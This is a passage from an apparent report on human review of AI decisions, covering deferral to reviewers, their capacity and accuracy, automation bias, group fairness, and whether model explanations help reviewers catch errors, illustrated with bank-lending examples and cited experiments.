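The model would refuse an applicant with a 12 percent chance of default. If the applicant would have repaid, the bank misses a profit of €600, so the expected loss from refusing is 0.88 × 600 = €528. A loan officer who reads the file might wrongly refuse half of the good borrowers with this score and wrongly lend to a fifth of the defaulters, each of whom costs the bank €5,400. The officer's expected loss would then be 0.88 × 0.5 × 600 + 0.12 × 0.2 × 5,400, or about €394. Adding €10 for the officer's time brings the cost of deferral to €404, which is less than €528, so deferral is worthwhile. If the officer lent to half of the defaulters instead, deferral would cost €598, and the bank would do better to leave the decision to the model.

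Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train a model to follow such a rule by adding one more output, "defer", to its usual answers. Training rewards the correct answer in every case, and also rewards "defer" in cases that a human expert got right, so the model can concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly. After training, the system follows whichever output scores highest. If the organisation later dismisses its reviewers, it will be left with a model that never learned to handle their share of the cases.

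The method also needs past cases with both a reviewer's decision and the true outcome, which a bank lacks for the applicants it refused.

### Tests with real reviewers

Madras and colleagues used simulated decision-makers. Real ones have given mixed results.

Deferring uncertain cases to people only helps if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and if people do better on those cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with more than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using questions on general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model alone was right 68.9 percent of the time. Choosing between the model's answer and the people's answer by confidence raised this to 69.3 percent, or about four more correct answers out of 952. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the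 questions, and the routing could not identify these questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7 percent and unaided people scored 28.4 percent, so deferring all of them would have lowered accuracy. However, the participants came from an online panel, and an experienced loan officer with a fuller file might add more.

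Routing worked better in an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). The best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. People also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which is a problem for a bank that has its officers approve every case. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz reached a similar conclusion in a medical experiment. It was usually best to give each case either to the person or to the AI, unless people could learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own knowledge properly.

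Assigning each case to either the model or a person is a second-best solution when each knows something the other doesn't. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an artificial example in which the model sees one feature of a case, the person sees another, and the right answer can depend on both. Even the best possible rule for choosing between them gets some cases wrong. A bank would have this problem if its model knew how past borrowers behaved and only the loan officer knew that the applicant had repaid a debt.

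Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that reviewers' accuracy depends on which cases they receive, contrary to what most deferral methods assume. They first applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays, with only about 3 percent of the training images in the rarer class. When the methods deferred roughly a tenth of all images, they deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the rarer class. A reviewer's queue can therefore contain a very different mix of cases from the full set.

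They then asked 226 people to each sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People classified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images showed smooth galaxies, but only 62 percent when nine in ten did. The researchers tentatively suggest that after a long run of identical answers, people doubted themselves and switched when they shouldn't have. They propose warning reviewers that most of their cases may have the same answer.

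Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks a reviewer's recent record and sends that reviewer fewer cases when it gets worse. The system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) counts the cases a reviewer has already handled and keeps the total within set limits. Both systems beat standard methods, but only with simulated reviewers. Zhang and colleagues' simulation also leaves out recovery during a session, so it can't show whether giving reviewers a break would work just as well.

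The best field evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious areas. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44 percent less reading work and no significant increase in false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that 12 percent fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

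The trial shows that an organisation can save a great deal of reviewers' time without getting worse results. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the routing rather than the marks on the images. Every mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist, whereas no person reviews an application when a bank automates the decisions its model is confident about.

### How routing can be unfair

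Applying the same confidence threshold to everyone can still help some groups much more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied models that abstain when their confidence is low. On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task of predicting hair colour from photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy fell.

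This happens when a model makes many of its mistakes about a group with high confidence. Suppose it decides 60 of a group's 100 cases correctly and 40 incorrectly, with high confidence in 30 of the correct decisions and 30 of the incorrect ones. If it defers the other 40 cases to a reviewer, its accuracy on the cases it still decides falls from 60 to 50 percent, and none of the 30 confident mistakes reaches the reviewer.

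The only medical dataset of the five, a set of chest X-rays, shows where such mistakes come from. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed yet.

Jones and colleagues largely avoided the problem by first training the models to be about equally accurate for every group, which requires data on group membership. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. Their figures cover only the cases that the models decided, so a group for which the models were less accurate could still gain overall if reviewers decided the remaining cases accurately.

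A system can also disadvantage a group by deferring its members' cases to a person too often. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse a hypothetical lender that withholds uncertain predictions from its staff. Groups that lenders have excluded tend to have thin or incomplete credit records, so the model is less certain about them. More of their applications go to manual review, where decisions take longer and depend more on the reviewer. Two equally creditworthy people may therefore go through different processes. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show staff every prediction and put a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. They admit that this may not improve decisions, since people find uncertainty hard to interpret. This approach also requires a person to decide every case.

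If reviewers are biased against a group, Madras and colleagues recommend that a less biased model defer that group's cases to them less often. This may produce fairer results, but the bank would have to tell members of that group that their membership makes them less likely to get a human review.

### How many cases reviewers can handle

If the bank defers 8 percent of its 10,000 weekly decisions, its reviewers receive 800 cases a week. At 20 minutes each, these take 267 hours, which is full-time work for seven to eight people. At two minutes each, they take 27 hours, less than one person's working week. The bank can advertise the same rate of human review either way, but in two minutes an officer can hardly do more than read the score and glance at the file.

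The other placements need more reviewers. Reviewing all 3,000 refusals for 20 minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about 28 reviewers. Approving all 10,000 decisions at the same pace takes about 90 reviewers. If a bank has only nine, they can spend about two minutes on each applicant.

The bank should therefore work out how long a proper review takes before it sets the threshold. If it has three reviewers who each work 36 hours a week, they can spend 20 minutes on each of 324 cases, or 3.2 percent of the total. Keeping the rate at 8 percent would cut each review to about eight minutes. The bank should then defer the 3.2 percent of cases in which a reviewer is most likely to improve the decision, which may not be the ones with the lowest confidence.

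The reviewers' workload can also change while the threshold stays fixed. In a recession, more applicants may look unlike past borrowers, and the share of uncertain cases might rise from 8 to 12 percent. A team that had 20 minutes for each case would then have about 13. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of deferral as varying with the state of the system, because reviewers have limited capacity. The bank could defer only the more uncertain cases when the queue grows, but applicants would then have a better chance of a human review in a quiet week than in a busy one.

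Reviewers should spend some of their time on cases that the model decided with high confidence. If a system defers only uncertain cases, reviewers give feedback only on those and can't catch confident mistakes like those Jones and colleagues found. Reviewing a random sample of 200 automated decisions a week, at 20 minutes each, would take about 67 hours, which would require about two more reviewers.

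## How reliably reviewers catch wrong and unfair outputs

Sending a case to a reviewer improves the decision only if the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Reviewers also overturn some outputs that were right, so counting only the errors they catch does not show how well they can tell the difference.

### Review as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse review with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal, such as a faint tone, from background noise. In a review, the signal is an error in the AI's output. Each case then has one of four results:

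| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The output is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

How often each result occurs depends on the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily the reviewer reports an error when something looks suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas. If H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and F is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns, then

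d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better sensitivity. A higher c means that the reviewer wants stronger evidence before overriding, and so raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors, which corrects 30 and leaves 20. The same reviewer overturns 10 percent of the 950 correct outputs, which creates 95 new errors. There are now 115 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as the AI made alone.

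To find the break-even point, let e be the AI's error rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more than they create:

eH > (1 − e)F, which means F < eH/(1 − e)

If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases (e = 0.05) and a reviewer catches 60 percent of its errors (H = 0.6), the reviewer can overturn at most 0.03/0.95, or about 3.2 percent, of the correct outputs before doing net harm. For a reviewer who catches every error, the limit is about 5.3 percent. The limit falls as the AI improves. For example, if the AI were wrong in only 1 percent of cases, a reviewer who caught 60 percent of its errors could overturn only about 0.6 percent of its correct outputs. The limit is also lower when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

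The bank would gain little by telling this reviewer to be more cautious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the best threshold for overriding. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer should override only when the evidence is 950/50 = 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. Under the theory's usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread, a reviewer with this sensitivity (d′ = 1.53) would catch about 6 of the 50 errors and create 3 or 4 new ones, leaving about 47. A larger reduction would require better sensitivity.

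Missing an error and raising a false alarm often do different amounts of harm, and an organisation can't tell whether its reviewers help until it has decided how bad each one is. If missing an error is k times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even rate is k times what it would be if they were equally bad. Suppose an agency reviews only refusals of benefits and considers a wrongful refusal ten times as bad as a wrongful payment. With the same error and hit rates, its break-even rate is about 32 percent, so a reviewer who overturns 10 percent of correct refusals is well worth having. For the profit-only bank, a wrongful refusal costs €600 and a bad loan €5,400, so the break-even rate falls to about 0.35 percent.

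A hit rate of 60 percent may also be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in them. At a hit rate of 30 percent, the break-even rate in the original example falls to 1.6 percent.

### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which explains how each can fail.

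A reviewer lacks causal power, the means of intervening, if the stop button is broken or the organisation ignores reviewers' corrections by default. Epistemic access means having the relevant information, including what an intervention would do. A loan officer who suspects a score is wrong but doesn't know how to get the file corrected has only partial epistemic access.

Self-control means that the reviewer can choose an action and carry it out. Someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles may get so bored that they can't stay focused, and they then lose this control even though they have all the equipment they need. The last condition, fitting intentions, fails if a racist reviewer in university admissions overrides the system to reject applicants of colour whom it ranked highly. Less malicious conflicts are probably more common. For example, a hiring manager who must invite only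 the best candidates may resist correcting an unfair shortlist if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper, and a reviewer who has to write a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. Their argument is conceptual, so it can help an organisation find out why review is failing but can't predict how many errors a reviewer will catch.

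In 2025, researchers from several fields met at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to develop these ideas. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), describes human oversight as the last layer of protection, which depends on the other safeguards and may be shared among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turned the discussions into a framework with at least three layers. One person corrects single outputs as they appear, developers study results in aggregate and retrain the model, and compliance officers enforce the rules. When the researchers applied the framework to a hiring system, they found that two people formally shared the oversight role, so each might leave a problem to the other.

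Gaube and colleagues also break epistemic access into steps. The relevant clue has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. In the phantom debt case, the bank might never have put the applicant's proof of repayment in the file. The officer might overlook it on page nine, or might see it and assume it refers to another loan. Only the last two failures are the officer's, and more training would not fix the first.

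An organisation can check for these conditions with a checklist or a test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that reviewers attended a course, but may not show whether they detect bad outputs. A test can measure this directly, though it costs more and its results may not apply elsewhere. It also needs a large sample. If reviewers overturn 3 percent of 300 correct outputs, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the bank still couldn't tell whether their true rate was above or below a 3.2 percent limit.

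### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. Participants heard the same ten recordings in each of four blocks, in a different order each time. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but set its accuracy at 90, 60, 50 and finally 0 percent across the four blocks. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before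 they listened. The others gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it, so the researchers could also measure their unaided performance.

With the AI's help, participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, and from the second block onwards it was higher than accuracy with the AI. In the last block, when every recommendation was wrong, participants' final answers still matched 42 percent of the recommendations, although they would have got some of those cases wrong anyway. Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without being prompted, that the system had become less reliable. Giving their own answer first did not protect participants, and in the last block those who did so were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the others.

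In the first block, participants made the opposite mistake and overrode the AI too often. It was right in 90 percent of cases and they were right in only 81 percent, so they must have overturned its correct answers in at least 9 percent of cases. Once the system had failed, they overrode it too rarely, possibly because their confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the system. This was a small laboratory study with no patients present. The sound and picture in the last block also came from different recordings, so the wrong recommendations may not fully explain the results there.

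Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has already seen. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI system, chosen at random. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, and they could easily work it out from a list showing which of the five answers were correct.

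When the fair mark was 8, teachers' own marks missed it by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and by 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. In the researchers' regression, the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. If caseworkers behave the same way, the errors they leave uncorrected will tend to be those that hurt the affected person. The experiment isolates the effect of the label well, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to anchoring, because no group marked the work without first seeing a 5.

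A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them misleading. Some participants worked alone and others saw recommendations that were right 70 percent of the time. The recommendations didn't significantly change accuracy or sensitivity, but people who saw them needed less evidence to answer "yes". In a fraud investigation, such a shift would mean more false accusations and fewer missed frauds, and an agency that tracked only overall accuracy wouldn't notice. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling real themes from false ones, but they didn't differ in how much evidence they needed. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise doesn't protect against the shift, but their participants came from an online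 panel, so the study is weaker evidence about experienced fraud investigators.

Errors in a good system are also harder for reviewers to catch because they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people labelling data with varying proportions of targets. The labellers missed more targets when targets were rarer, and in one study they missed over half when 10 percent of the items were targets. In the example above, only 5 percent of outputs are wrong.

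Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. Combining several people's judgements reduced errors in almost every condition of the labelling study, but not where individuals already missed more than half of the targets. This is because, if each reviewer independently misses 60 percent of errors, a majority vote of three misses 65 percent and a vote of five misses 68 percent. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, described earlier, people began to misjudge the common type of image, so a queue made up mostly of one type of case can lead to false alarms as well as misses.

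Time pressure makes reviewing harder. Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer with only a few seconds to respond may not learn enough to judge the output, and may lose the power to act if the chance to override passes too quickly. Benk and Miller's experiment gives indirect evidence of how long independent judgement takes. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept the same threshold as people working alone, but needed 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who simply got a recommendation. Participants were not rushed, so the experiment does not show the effect of a deadline. But an organisation that bases its staffing on the faster time leaves reviewers little time to use the slower method.

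Reviewers may become worse at spotting errors over time, because the AI now does the work on which they used to practise. Schlicker and colleagues raise this concern about physicians who rely on accurate systems for a long time. Their experiment covered only 40 recordings, over which participants' unaided confidence fell but their unaided accuracy did not. To detect a loss of skill, a hospital would have to test the same physicians without AI before they started using it and again months or years later.

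### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. The paper measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

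The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Combining the two improved on both when people were the stronger (g = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was the stronger (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
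| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Involving people raised errors per 100 cases from 27 to 31 for the hotel reviews but cut them from 27 to 10 for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the AI, which would give them greater sensitivity in the sense used above.

These experiments mostly predate today's generative AI, but a newer analysis suggests that the problem persists. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so the problem might have been disappearing. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and code new experiments, and covers 420 papers on generative AI. It found that people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than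 whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Performance was better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes.

These results give little reason to expect that routinely reviewing every file will reduce errors at a bank whose model predicts repayment better than its loan officers do. They are less informative about cases where an officer has evidence the model lacks, such as proof that a debt was repaid. They also measure only task performance, and there are other reasons to involve a person.

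### Why unfairness to a group is hard to see in one file

A reviewer can discover a false debt in a single file, but can only detect a difference in approval rates between two groups by comparing many files.

Suppose a model approves 40 percent of one group's applications and 30 percent of another's. A reviewer handles 50 files, 25 from each group, and on average sees 10 approvals in the first group and 7 or 8 in the second. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two rates varies by chance, is

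√(0.4 × 0.6/25 + 0.3 × 0.7/25) = 0.134

or 13.4 percentage points. The real gap of 10 points is less than one standard error. In roughly a quarter of such batches, the disadvantaged group would get at least as many approvals as the other. The reviewer would need about 180 files from each group before the gap was twice the standard error. If ten reviewers each handled 50 files and the bank pooled their records, the gap would be 2.4 standard errors, so someone with access to all 500 decisions could see a pattern that none of the ten could. Gaube and colleagues accordingly assign the monitoring of group fairness to people who look at many decisions over days or weeks.

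Finding a gap does not show which refusals caused it, and each refusal may look defensible. A gap also doesn't prove unfairness, because fairness criteria can conflict. Langer, Baum and Schlicker therefore say someone must choose a standard of fairness before using signal detection to judge fairness. The same override could count as a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the example of a company that sells hiring software with its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether a reviewer at an employer that buys the software must accept those rates as the definition of fair.

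A reviewer can still notice some unfairness in a single file, such as when the system used an attribute it shouldn't have, ignored a relevant circumstance or departed from the organisation's own rule. But the reviewer usually can't compare the case with how others were treated. An official who is rude to an immigrant, for example, may be rude to everybody. With a model, the rerun test that Kleinberg and colleagues describe may supply that comparison.

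In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge such cases one at a time. Participants learned a company's rule for using three performance scores to award pay raises. They then saw each employee's name, portrait, scores and pay decision, and flagged the decisions they suspected of bias. Because they knew the rule, they could recognise an undeserved refusal or raise without seeing anyone else's file. But a decision that broke the rule was only a reason for suspicion, since the managers might have had other information.

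Across the studies, people were more inclined to suspect discrimination when a decision harmed the employee or fitted a familiar pattern, such as a woman being denied a raise. Both factors affected response bias, the tendency to call a decision discriminatory, but harm had much less effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell discriminatory decisions from fair ones. A reviewer may therefore overlook an undeserved favour, or the unfair treatment of someone who doesn't look like a typical victim, even when the file contains the evidence.

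## What explanations of the model give the reviewer

A loan officer who sees only "refuse, 12 percent" has little basis for judging the output, so many organisations also show reviewers an explanation, meaning information about why the model gave that output. Software can approximate the model around one case, divide the score among the applicant's features, or find a change to the file that would reverse the decision. A developer can also build a model simple enough to read, and a language model can generate a written explanation of its output. None of these methods directly shows a reviewer whether the output is wrong.

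### How software produces an explanation

LIME, whose weights a European Commission experiment showed to reviewers, describes a complicated model by building a simple one that only has to match it near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain a refusal, the software makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the model on each. It then looks for a short weighted sum of features, g, that makes this total as small as possible:

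Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's score for the altered file z, and π(z) is a weight that is larger the closer z is to the real file. The weights in g are the explanation, and might show that debt counted heavily against this applicant and income slightly in their favour. They hold only for similar files, and if the model behaves erratically even among those, no weighted sum will describe it well. The altered copies are also random, so a second run can give somewhat different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

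Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its features. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average score when the model has only the features in S and the software fills in the rest from a reference group. The fraction of factorials gives equal weight to every order in which the features could be added.

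A hypothetical lender uses only income and debt to score applicants out of 100 (higher is better). The baseline is 50, the average applicant's score. One applicant scores 60 on income alone, 40 on debt alone and 44 on both.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 50 = +10 | 44 − 60 = −16 |
| Debt, then income | 44 − 40 = +4 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average | +7 | −13 |

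The contributions account for the whole score, since 50 + 7 − 13 = 44. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only contributions that have this property and two others. One of those is that a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. With 20 features there are more than a million sets of features, so in practice the software estimates the values from a sample.

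A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the file that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. The software searches for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. For the applicant with the phantom debt, it might report that without the debt, the estimated chance of default would have been 7 percent and the bank would have lent.

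Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations to help affected people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. People can use these explanations without understanding the model's internal workings. But the smallest change that would alter the decision may be useless to an applicant, for instance if it would require them to be five years older, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that giving several explanations will often help.

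### What the contributions leave out

The contributions in the worked example break down the score of 44 exactly, but they don't show whether 44 is the right score. A bad model's contributions would add up exactly too. If the file still listed a debt that the applicant repaid two years ago, the debt would get the same −13 as one still owed, because the model uses only the file. The contributions also don't show whether the lender should count a feature at all, or what the file leaves out, such as a job that starts next month.

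A feature's contribution can differ from the effect of changing that feature. The average score with this applicant's income and other people's debts is 60, which is 16 points more than the applicant's score. An officer who sees a contribution of −13 for debts might conclude that the difference would be 13 points. The −13 is an average over two orders, and only one of them matches the officer's question.

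The contributions also depend on the reference group. If the lender compares the applicant with the people it approved rather than with everyone who applied, the baseline might be 70, with 66 for income alone, 50 for debt alone and still 44 for both. The contributions are then −5 for income and −21 for debt. The income that counted in the applicant's favour now counts against them, although neither the model nor the file has changed.

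*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the calculation that differ in how they fill in missing features. Some draw each feature independently, so they may run the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as an unemployed applicant with a large salary. A reviewer who sees a bar chart of contributions usually cannot tell which version produced it.

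### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

Early experiments were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from AI systems about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference.

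Highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right but, in the beer reviews and the law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. The average did not show these opposite effects. Highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure brought no significant improvement, even when a human expert chose the passages, so poor explanations were probably not the only problem.

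Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 people using models that behaved identically but differed in how much of their workings people could see. People predicted a model's output more accurately when it was transparent and had few features. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would help them, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

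Newer experiments have found much the same. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 analysts, some of them fraud professionals, review 3,735 cases with one of the eight kinds of Shapley value or with no explanation. None of the eight made the analysts more accurate, but explanations made them more confident. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud detection company, which had no obvious interest in this result. The researchers also found that the technical measures developers use to rate explanations, such as how concentrated the contributions are on a few features, poorly predicted which explanations analysts found clear or useful.

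In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode 40.0 percent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations improved overall accuracy, but mainly by making people agree more. If the same rates held for a yes-or-no system that was right 90 percent of the time, reviewers would decide correctly in about 67 percent of cases without explanations and 71 percent with them, which is less often than the system alone.

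In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could then switch. Among people with no experience of AI, written explanations led 76.7 percent to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong, but 73.3 percent also switched when the AI was wrong. People with experience were more selective, with 51.1 percent switching when the AI was right and 36.9 percent when it was wrong, so training might help. Bar charts misled the experienced group in 59.0 percent of cases, more often than text did.

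People also tend to like explanations that don't improve their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people using a scheduling tool. Participants welcomed the explanations and spent time looking at them, but accepted about as many of the tool's suggestions as before and were no more confident. So an organisation can't find out whether explanations work by asking staff whether they find them helpful.

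### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Defenders of explanations reply that most of these experiments used the wrong kind. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. A line drawn through a maze does this well, because checking whether the line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. Highlighting words in a beer review doesn't help the reader verify the answer, because they still have to read the rest to know whether the review is positive.

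Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In their account, people decide whether to rely on an AI by weighing the effort of checking its answer against the benefit. Explanations that made checking much less work than doing the task did lead people to accept fewer wrong answers.

This accounts for many of the disappointing results, and it suggests where explanations could help a bank. An officer with two minutes for each file can't read all of it. If the screen shows that the refusal depends on one debt and gives the lender's name, the officer can spend that time looking for proof of repayment. This kind of explanation does little for an applicant whose data are correct, because nobody can check today whether that person will default next year. It could also do harm if officers stop looking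 at the parts of the file it doesn't mention.

The type of explanation may also matter. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) cites a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21 percent compared with scores for each feature. That supports the reply, since a counterfactual gives the reviewer a specific fact to check.

A recent fact-checking experiment is harder to reconcile with it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes showing participants an AI's verdict on a claim next to the documents it was based on. Some also got an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, and everyone could accept the verdict or ask for more research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found that neither explanation changed how often participants accepted wrong verdicts,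 although they rated both as more helpful than no explanation. Participants could have compared the explanation with the documents, but they had limited time and only eight claims to judge, so they may not have had enough reason to do the extra work.

### Explanations and unfair decisions

An explanation might reveal discrimination even if it doesn't help with ordinary errors. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* by asking 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short online biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone who got the AI's help saw the same recommendations. Six were wrong, all in line with stereotypes. The AI mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

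One group saw no explanation. Another saw LIME highlights from a model that used words relevant to the job, such as "research". A third saw highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "she". The groups' accuracy was 59.5 percent with no explanation, 56.9 percent with job-related highlights and 58.0 percent with gendered ones, and the differences were not significant. The AI's recommendations were right in 8 of the 14 cases, or 57 percent.

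The highlights did change how fair people thought the AI was. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw job-related words rated its fairness 3.5 on average, while those who saw gendered words rated it 2.5. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation, but these overrides were no more accurate.

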